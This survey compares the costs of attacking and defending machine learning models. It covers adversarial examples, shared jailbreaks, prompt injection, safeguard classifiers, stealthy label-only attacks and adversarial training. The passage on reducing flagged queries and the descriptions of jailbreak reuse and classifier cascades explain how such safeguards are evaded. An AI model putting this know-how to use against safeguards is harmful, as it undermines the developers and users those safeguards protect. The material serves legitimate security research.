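# The cost of breaking and the cost of hardening machine learning models, 2013 to 2026

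## What counts as the cost of breaking or hardening a model

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Image classifiers name what is in a picture. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, read text and write a continuation. People can deliberately make both kinds misbehave. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) dates the academic study of such attacks on neural networks to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that minor changes to an image could greatly change a model's output. Some researchers have since looked for less costly attacks, while others have tried to make attacks more costly. Comparing the costs of attack and defence takes some care, because they fall on different people at different times and because "relative cost" can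 mean at least three things.

### Attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's interests. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes prompt injection to the way language models take in data and instructions through a single channel, with no firm boundary between the two.

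A universal jailbreak can be reused across questions, but studies set different thresholds for it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, define it as a strategy that consistently gets past safeguards on most of the target questions in a domain. In their tests at the AI company Anthropic, they used eight questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

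Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access, they can inspect a model's internals and compute which change to an input will do the most damage. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it. Attackers sometimes develop an attack on such a model and then use it against a closed one. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. NIST's survey describes how adaptive attacks defeated more than a dozen published defences against adversarial examples. An estimate based only on off-the-shelf attacks therefore probably overstates the cost of breaking a model.

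Developers can defend a model through adversarial training, which means training it on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers so that it learns to resist them. They have to keep generating fresh attacks during training, which takes a lot of computation, and NIST notes that the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Developers of language models also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and safeguard classifiers, which screen inputs and outputs. These classifiers are either separate models or small detectors that read the main model's internal signals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one arrangement from January 2026, in which a small detector checks every exchange using signals the language model has already computed while writing its answer. If the detector flags an exchange, a stronger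 classifier reads the question and answer together and decides whether to block. Companies also monitor accounts and ban users. Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans are all called safeguards.

### Who pays, and when

An attacker's costs include computing, queries, skilled labour and the risk of being caught. These overlap, since a query to a commercial model incurs a fee and also exposes the sender to detection. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, point out that repeated hostile queries can bring rate limits, warnings and the suspension of an account. A failed attack can leave the attacker worse off than no attack because, as *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) observes, the defender may learn from it. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt even when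 they know every component.

Defenders pay to train the model and its safeguards, to run the screening, and to hire people for red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break the system to find its weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming for their classifiers. Over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, also counts. It falls on ordinary users and is not a direct expense for the defender, but it still matters commercially. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of the same system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that the two together limited where the company could deploy it.

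The timing of a cost matters as much as its size. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* separates an attacker's preparation, which takes time even if no attack follows, from the ongoing costs of computing and per-prediction fees. Defenders' costs can be divided the same way, with one additional category.

| When the cost falls | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in advance | Studying the target, learning the craft, building tools | Training the model and its safeguards, red-teaming before release |
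| With each attack | Queries, computing, hours of searching, accounts lost to bans | Investigating the account, closing the hole |
| With each query served | Nothing | Screening, plus harmless requests refused |

The two sides differ most in the bottom row. A company cannot know beforehand which of its users is the attacker, so it screens everyone. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system in which a light classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model roughly three times as expensive. If one reading by the expensive model costs one unit, screening 100 exchanges costs about 33 units for the light classifier and 10 for the expensive model. The light classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, the same share the researchers report, and nearly all of that money is spent on reading innocent conversations.

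An attacker who has found a jailbreak can reuse it and share it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that 803 user accounts had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five of the jailbreaks worked on 95% of attempts against the leading chatbots of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a public site, active from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked.

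Collections like these prove that people share jailbreaks, but they don't show how often others reuse them. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured reuse in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guarded accounts with a language model and attacked each other's accounts by submitting text. Each player could read every attack on their own account. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. The rate was 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating in the game but had never reached the player. In 23.2% of the successful hijacks in the sample, the attacker used a text they had first received from someone else.

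The game rewarded attacking, and most of the reuse came from players who were already doing it, so the 10% figure doesn't predict what would happen outside the game. Exposure also helped defenders. Breached players who returned within a week changed their defences in 78% of cases, and attacks of the same family then succeeded against them 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other defenders. A shared jailbreak takes little effort to reuse, but it is also easier for the defender to find and block.

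### Work factor, and why a success rate is not a price

Security engineers have long called the effort an attacker must spend to break a system its work factor. Sometimes they can calculate it. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values, which would exhaust a person typing guesses by hand, but a machine that tries a million a second would finish in less than half a second. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because the attacker is searching for flaws whose number and location are unknown. NIST also notes that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the security proofs that support much of cryptography. Researchers therefore have to measure the work factor by attacking the model, and the result depends on who attacks and how hard they try.

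Cost imposition is the strategy of making an opponent's work more expensive rather than impossible. A defender who cannot make a system unbreakable may still be able to make breaking it not worthwhile. Evtimov and colleagues set a demanding standard for this strategy, under which a small defensive effort should force a disproportionately large one on the attacker. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the same thinking to language models. They argue that defenders should give up on perfect robustness and instead raise the attacker's minimum cost enough to deter realistic opponents. Attackers can also use cost imposition by running up the defender's bills.

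Most published results, however, report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target requests on which an attack works. On its own, this rate is a very poor measure of cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

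Comparisons of attacks have to state how many queries the attacker is allowed, because the ranking can change with that number. He et al. ran existing attacks on 200 harmful requests to one small open-weight model. With five queries allowed per request, an attack steered by a second language model succeeded on 60.5% of the requests and simple repeated sampling on 43.5%. With 100 queries allowed, repeated sampling was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%.

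*TRACE* (2026) gives a simple repair. Divide the average effort per target, failures included, by the success rate:

cost per successful break = average effort per target ÷ attack success rate

Suppose one attack uses an average of 5 queries per target and works half the time, while another uses 400 and works 80% of the time. The first takes 10 queries per success and the second takes 500, so the attack with the higher success rate has fifty times the cost per break. *TRACE* then scores a defence by dividing the cost per break when the defence is in place by the cost per break without it.

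*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) lowers an attack's score for each extra call to the target, because every call gives the defender another chance to notice. A successful attack scores 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)², where K is the number of extra calls it used and N is the most it was allowed. The score reflects differences in effort but doesn't estimate their cost in money. Menon and Cheng chose the 0.2 themselves, and with that value an attack that uses all its extra calls still scores 0.8.

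Researchers also disagree about the unit. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual unit of computing work, but He and colleagues object that equal amounts of computing can mean very different exposure to the target, and that outsiders cannot know how much computing a closed model uses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the dollar price of finding a reusable universal jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the most cautious advice, recommending separate counts for calls to the target, calls that write new attack prompts, calls that judge the results, and gradient computations (white-box calculations of which change to make). Separate counts are less convenient than one number, but they let readers apply their own prices.

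### Three ratios

Once both sides' costs are in dollars, there are at least three ways to compare them.

- The price-to-budget ratio sets the price of one break against the defender's whole budget.
- The marginal ratio is the rise in the price of a break for each extra dollar of defence.
- The aggregate ratio sets total spending by all attackers against total spending by all defenders.

The price-to-budget ratio makes the most striking headlines but is the least useful for decisions, because it compares one attacker's purchase with a defence that works against everybody. Someone deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal ratio, which is also the closest of the three to what security writers call the offence-defence balance, meaning which side gains more from an equal increase in spending. The aggregate ratio describes the whole contest, but it requires a count of attackers, which hardly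 anyone has.

In an example with invented figures, a defence costs 15 million dollars a year and raises the cost of breaking the model from 300 dollars to 14,000. There are 1,000 would-be attackers and, for simplicity, each wants one break a year.

| Ratio | Each attacker finds a separate break | All share one break |
|---|---|---|
| Price-to-budget | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Marginal | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
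| Aggregate | 0.93 | 0.0009 |

The price-to-budget ratio makes the defence look like a failure, because the defender pays over a thousand dollars for every dollar that a successful attacker pays. *TRACE*'s measure makes the same defence look excellent, because a break now costs 47 times as much as before. The aggregate ratio can support either conclusion, depending on whether attackers share breaks. If all 1,000 attackers must find their own break, their combined cost rises by 1,000 × 13,700 = 13.7 million dollars, close to what the defender spent; with 1,095 attackers, the two sums would match. If one attacker finds a break and posts it, the combined cost rises by 13,700 dollars, and the other 999 pay nothing. If the defender finds and closes the shared break every month, so that someone has to buy a new one twelve times a year, the attackers pay 168,000 dollars in total, still only about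 a ninetieth of the defence budget.

The marginal ratio is close to the price-to-budget ratio here only because the defence started from nothing. Suppose the company spends another million dollars, also an invented figure, and this raises the price of a break from 14,000 to 42,000 dollars. Each new dollar of defence then adds 2.8 cents to the price of a break, about thirty times what each of the first 15 million added. Against 1,000 separate attackers, the extra million imposes 28 million dollars in costs. The price-to-budget ratio would still be only about a quarter of a cent per dollar, which would make the whole programme look hopeless.

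The aggregate ratio can also mislead. Suppose that at 14,000 dollars per break, all but ten of the thousand attackers give up. Total attacker spending is then 140,000 dollars, down from 300,000 when a break cost 300 dollars. The ratio now looks worse for the defender, even though 99% of the attackers have given up. If one of the remaining ten publishes a break, the 990 who gave up can use it for free.

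The units of a cost figure can also mislead. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) calculates an exchange ratio for a decoy computer system that keeps intruders busy. The attacker's score, 0.29, combines the number of commands, the time spent and the number of visits. The defender's score, about 0.6, mostly reflects the computing that the decoy uses. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of roughly 0.5. Both scores are fractions of the largest values seen in the same set of sessions, so the ratio does not mean that intruders lost fifty cents for each dollar spent on defence. The paper cautions that such a ratio is useful only for ranking decoys against each other.

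## Cheap attacks and expensive robust training in image classifiers

For most of the decade after 2013, research on attacks and defences focused on image classifiers. That work is now mostly in the past, and the newest model on the field's main leaderboard dates from 2024. It is still useful for comparing the computation that attack and defence require, because researchers used the same few image datasets and could measure both sides in the same units. The most widely used dataset, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The usual rule lets an attacker change every colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit that researchers write as 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when attacked within this limit.

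### What an attack costs in computing

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in 2013 by running a numerical optimisation on each image to search for a very small change that would produce a wrong answer. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues reduced this to one step. Their method computes a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's error, and then changes all the values at once in the direction that increases the error. Aleksander Madry and colleagues went back to several smaller steps in 2017, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeded a set limit. Their method takes more computation but finds errors that the single step misses.

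The natural unit for measuring this computation is the forward pass, in which the model processes one image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the extra computation for an image's gradient at about one more forward pass. A single-step attack therefore takes about as much computation as two passes, and a ten-step attack about as much as twenty.

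This can be converted into a cost per successful break using accuracy figures from *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) for a small network on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit. Each correct answer that the attack makes wrong counts as a success.

| Model's training | Attack | Passes per image | Correct answers overturned | Passes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single step | 2 | 93% | 2.2 |
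| Ordinary | Ten steps | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Adversarial | Single step | 2 | 31% | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | Ten steps | 20 | 36% | 55 |

On this measure, adversarial training roughly tripled the minimum number of passes per break, from 2.2 to 6.4. That increase is tiny and doesn't reflect most of what the training achieved. The ten-step attack failed on 64% of the images that the trained model had classified correctly. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks and needs much more computation, but it still failed on 58%. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image needs about six passes, but one who needs a particular image misclassified may not succeed at all within the 8/255 limit. That limit is a convention of the benchmark, and nobody can enforce it on a real attacker.

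### What an attack costs in queries

Attackers who cannot see inside a model have to estimate the gradient by sending queries, and most of the attack's effort goes into those queries. ZOO (2017) and Square Attack (2020) use the model's confidence in each possible answer. Other attacks use only the final label, which carries much less information, so query counts from the two settings are not directly comparable.

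The number of queries that label-only attacks needed fell quickly. The first such attack, Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needed fewer because it used the returned labels to estimate a gradient near the point where the label flips. With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, about 70% of its adversarial examples stayed within 8/255. Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

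Attacks on larger images take more queries. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, HopSkipJump took 10,000 to 15,000 queries to match white-box attacks when any wrong label counted as success. 25,000 queries were not enough when Chen and colleagues required a specific wrong label. A later label-only attack called RayS needs fewer queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran both attacks in the same ImageNet test and measured a median of 328 queries for RayS to get within 8/255, against 3,591 for HopSkipJump.

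A rate limit does little to stop attacks that need so few queries. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 3,591 queries take about two minutes and 328 take about eleven seconds.

Debenedetti and colleagues object to counting all queries alike. Many classifiers exist to catch something, such as malware or nude images on a social network. A query that the classifier lets through costs the attacker almost nothing, while one that it flags can lead to a suspended account. They propose this measure:

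cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

In the ImageNet test, a query drew a flag whenever the classifier gave it the image's original label. Every attack tested drew flags on at least half of its queries. RayS had a larger share of its queries flagged than HopSkipJump (74% against 50%), but it sent so few queries that it drew far fewer flags, 244 against 1,789. At invented prices of a tenth of a cent per query and a dollar per flag, HopSkipJump would cost about $1,793 per image and RayS about $244. Query fees would make up less than $4 of the first total and 33 cents of the second.

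Attackers can make fewer flagged queries by making more harmless ones. The problem resembles finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with each broken egg representing a flagged query. Halving the range each time finds the answer among 1,000 floors in about ten drops, about half of which break an egg. Climbing one floor at a time breaks only one egg but may take 1,000 drops. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to use the second approach. Their version of RayS needed 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries than the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. The trade benefits attackers when being flagged is much worse for them than making extra queries.

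The same trick worked badly for HopSkipJump when the limit applied to the total length of the change across the image, not to each colour value. Flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while harmless ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. The trick is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs the attacker about 1,000 times as much as a harmless one.

The researchers also tested a commercial detector of sexual images on 200 pictures. RayS needed a median of 172 flagged queries, and the stealthier version 79, to reduce the change to 32/255, which is still visible and four times the usual limit. The commercial service was much harder to fool than the laboratory models. The researchers suggest this is probably because it accepts only ordinary image files, which store colour values as whole numbers, so attacks that rely on tiny adjustments lose much of their precision. Counts from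 laboratory models may therefore understate how many flagged queries an attacker needs in practice, even before any accounts are banned.

### Why robust training costs nine times as much

Adversarial training makes the defender do the attacker's work as well. Its goal, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it, is to

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) from D of [ the maximum over δ in S of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

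Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the population of labelled images that the model should handle. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of permitted changes, such as all those within 8/255. The model is f, and θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the maximisation inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the most damaging permitted change. In the minimisation outside, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss low despite that change.

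Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate the solution by running a multi-step attack on every image in every round of training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation needed for the common recipe with ten attack steps. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per image, one to get the model's answer and two to work out how to adjust the parameters. The robust version takes the equivalent of 27 passes, nine times as many. It uses one on the clean image, twenty for the ten attack steps, two to compare the model's answers on the clean and attacked images, and four to adjust the parameters for both.

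The obvious way to reduce the computation in robust training is to train against an attack that needs less. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues used each gradient computation both to alter the image and to update the model. A year later Eric Wong and colleagues trained against a single-step attack that starts from a random point within the limit on changes to the image. Teymourian and colleagues count two forward passes and two backward passes (which compute gradients) per batch of images for single-step training, and eleven of each for ten-step training.

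Single-step training can fail in a well-known way called catastrophic overfitting. At some point, often within a single pass through the training images, the model learns to resist only the single-step attack it trains against. Its accuracy under that attack rises sharply, sometimes above its accuracy on clean images, while its accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to nearly zero. A developer who tests only with the single-step attack would miss the failure.

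Wong and colleagues added the random start to prevent this, but in later tests it often failed to. Teymourian and colleagues retrained the method on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. On one small network it kept 42.5% robust accuracy, close to the 46.2% of full ten-step training. On another small network it averaged 14.2% with a spread of 20 points, as would happen if one run in three survived and the others collapsed. On a larger network its robust accuracy was zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 35.8% for the same method at the same attack limit on what appears to be the same larger architecture, and zero when the attacker may make bigger changes. So the outcome depends on details of the training set-up that the two teams handled differently. The older method of Shafahi and colleagues did better in the retests, with 42% to 44% on all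 four CIFAR-10 networks.

Developers can often fix a failing method by changing its settings, but each attempt requires another training run. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method which needs many attempts should no longer be called fast. A single-step method takes two passes where multi-step training takes eleven, so five or six runs use up its whole advantage. Teymourian's team tried ten combinations of one competing method's three settings on a set of medical images, and the best reached 32.6% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. Another method reached 37.1% on the medical images after adjustment, but the same adjustment lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 48.7% to 39.8%.

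Their own method, SORA, estimates how sharply the loss curves around the images and adjusts the size of the training step accordingly, with almost no extra computation. With one fixed group of settings, it reached 43.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 35.5% on the medical images, where two well-known rivals scored less than 2%. SORA also needed tuning, though. The team tried 27 combinations of settings on each of three image sets and used the medical images to calibrate two of the three settings. Across those combinations, robust accuracy on the medical images ranged from 19.9% to 46.9% under a ten-step attack. More encouragingly, SORA also beat the three single-step rivals on a 100-class portion of ImageNet, for which the team did no tuning. If the settings carry over as well elsewhere, later users can save computation without repeating the search.

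### Paying for a guarantee

A model that survives every known attack may still fall to the next one, and many published defences did. Randomized smoothing avoids this by offering a proof. The defender adds random noise to an image many times over, classifies every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how far an attacker must move the image before that answer can change. In its simplest form the guaranteed distance is

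R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so it is zero when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches one. R is again a total length across the image.

The expense comes from p. The defender can only estimate it by sampling, and has to use a cautious lower estimate for the guarantee to hold. Suppose the defender accepts a 0.1% risk that the estimate is too high, and suppose every one of n noisy copies gets the same label, the best possible result. The lower estimate is then 0.001 to the power 1/n, which gives these distances:

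| Noisy copies classified | Largest distance the defender can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

With smoothing, each tenfold increase in computing extends the guarantee by less than the one before. More noise would also extend it, but noise makes the images harder to classify. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing, but only once, and afterwards the model classifies each image in the usual single forward pass. Smoothing needs thousands of passes for each image that the defender wants to certify, whether or not anyone is attacking. A ten-step attack on an ordinary model takes about twenty passes. A defender can take a vote over fewer noisy copies and skip the certificate, but the certificate is the main reason to use smoothing.

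### How much robustness more computing buys

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% with Madry and colleagues' 2017 model to 71% with the best model of 2023. The leading models were often very large, and came from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how much further money alone could raise robust accuracy.

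They trained 320 models, using more than ten thousand hours of processor time, and varied the size of the network, the training objective, the number of attack steps and the use of artificial images. They then divided the range of computing budgets into 19 bands, took the best model in each and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy = 50.86 × (FLOPs)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, extra computing barely improves accuracy. Ten times the computing multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would lift a model from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the computing. That last figure is uncertain because the published exponent is rounded. With 0.015 the multiple would be about 29,000, and with 0.005 it would be in the tens of trillions. The figure also extrapolates far beyond the tested budgets, which covered only a hundredfold range. Still, extra computing looks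 like a poor purchase at any exponent near 0.01, and the electricity bill grew almost in proportion to the FLOPs.

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a larger study a year later and found that some of the waste came from poor choices. Over 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the artificial images that made up most of the data. They described the results with a formula of this kind:

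loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the runs, letting B and E vary with image quality. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. E is what remains when N and D are unlimited.

According to the formula, the previous record-holding network was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on the same budget, scored 71.6%, about a percentage point higher, and took less than a third as much compute to run. Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 73.7% by training a bigger network on 500 million images, which took over 10^21 FLOPs.

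A 40-step attack on the previous record-holder takes about 6 × 10^12 FLOPs per image, based on Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues' count of 77.6 billion operations per forward pass. The compute used to train the new record-holder would be enough for roughly 160 million such attacks. This ratio only compares a single attack with a whole training run. The formula is a better guide to what more training compute would achieve. It predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 FLOPs. That is a billion times the compute of the record run, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024.

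The exact number is unreliable because it comes from extending a curve nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. It also assumes today's training methods, and the 79-million-parameter network shows that better methods can help a lot. But the two studies used different formulas and different data, and both found that extra computing alone improves robustness very little.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

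If no amount of training can get a model past the predicted ceiling of 90%, perhaps the last tenth of the images have no right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by having three team members and the language model GPT-4 try to classify the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong.

Some of the images no longer matched their labels in the eyes of human judges, including one labelled "horse". The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the judges agreed on the same "wrong" label, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of something else. The other invalid images were too unclear to classify.

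About 28% of the record model's failures are therefore an artefact of the test, which still counts the original label as correct when the image has changed too much for that label to fit. Without these invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human score rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. The model is closer to a perfect score but still about 17 points behind people.

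The human figures are rough because there were only three judges, all from the research team, and the 90.5% assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right. The attack was also designed to fool the model, so the figure doesn't show how people would do on images designed to fool them. Still, the 90.5% is close to the ceiling that the formula predicted from training runs alone, which makes it more likely that the ceiling comes from the images.

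### The leaderboard in 2026 and the loss of ordinary accuracy

Progress on this benchmark has nearly stopped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed RobustBench, the leaderboard that tracks these scores, in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024. The top CIFAR-10 entry at the 8/255 limit had 75.3% robust accuracy, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' record. That entry uses the same network design as theirs, with a modification applied after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the Bartoldson model first, but Bunzel's list is later and gives the score of the entry above it.

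Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy robust models lose on unattacked images, which robustness papers seldom report. He compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard both with the best ordinarily trained model on the same image set and with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The accuracy gaps are in percentage points.

| Image set and limit on changes | Robust models | Mean accuracy, ordinary images | Mean accuracy under attack | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture |
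|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much robust training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models use designs that robustness researchers rarely adopt. The column is approximate because about half the comparisons use a related architecture when nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the gaps ranged from 4 to 14 points.

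The average robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit misclassifies 12.5% of ordinary images, while similar networks with ordinary training would misclassify about 5%. This gap of 7.6 points means that the robust model makes about two and a half times as many errors even without an attack. Mean accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 87.1% for robust models published in 2018 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust classifier on the list gets 93.6% of ordinary images right, but the best ordinary model gets 99.5%, so the robust one makes about thirteen times as many errors on these images.

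## What theory and scaling experiments say happens when both sides spend more

Most of the image studies held the attack fixed and measured how much extra computing helped the defender. In practice both budgets grow, and the outcome depends on which side gains more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence can change as the budgets grow. Writers on military strategy have often treated this ratio as constant, so that if 3 million dollars of attack just overcomes 1 million of defence, 6 million just overcomes 2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe write about invasions and hacking, but researchers have since asked the same question about language models.

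### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

A contest success function gives the success that an attacker can expect from any pair of budgets, A for the attacker and D for the defender:

expected success = F(A, D)

Success can mean territory captured, flaws found or simply the chance of winning. One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples is a hunt for flaws in software. A program contains N flaws that nobody has found yet. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and neither side spends more than N, then

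expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D)/N is the share of them that the defender has not fixed. With ten flaws the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker can use | Effort the attacker would need to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
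| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. As both search more, the defender eventually fixes most of the flaws, and the attacker keeps finding ones that no longer work. The last column shows the same shift, with the attacker needing only 1.8 times as much effort to keep up when the defender's effort rises from 1 to 5, but five times as much when it rises from 5 to 9.

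The model assumes that the contest has only one round, that the two sides discover flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that effort stays equally productive until every flaw is found. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several of these assumptions and still found that increased spending by both sides first favors the attacker and then the defender. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with similar automated tools.

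More generally, they show that growth must eventually favour defence if four conditions hold: full protection of any one point stops attacks there, the defender can afford full protection everywhere, the attacker can find a gap if the defender spends less than that, and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it gets through somewhere.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it holds for missiles fired at a ship, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. If each side fires the same number and an interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker and never starts to favor the defender.

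For language models, more spending on both sides could favor either attackers or defenders. A developer can fix a jailbreak once someone reports it, much like a software flaw. But nobody knows how many jailbreaks a model has, and retraining can create new ones, so developers may never be able to fix them all. Theory alone can't settle which side gains, so researchers have had to test attacks against defenses on real models.

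### What happens when both computing budgets double

The most direct test is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation FAR.AI. They used two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers, because a classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong and even a tiny model can do simple classification well.

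The six classification tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless, checking whether two passwords matched, and finding the longer of two words. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful questions, and another language model judged whether they had answered.

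All three attacks added a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the input. One chose the tokens at random, one used gradients to choose them, and one searched for them without gradients. As in the image tests, an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. Adding compute helped the attacker much more consistently, and the attack success rate rose smoothly in both model families.

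The team then adversarially trained the Pythia classifiers, of up to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers, of up to 7 billion. In each round they attacked 200 examples, with an attack that grew stronger over the rounds, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computing in total.

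To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2%. For each trained model they plotted the computing spent on adversarial training against the computing that the gradient attack then needed to reach 2%. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

attack computing = k × (defence computing)^s

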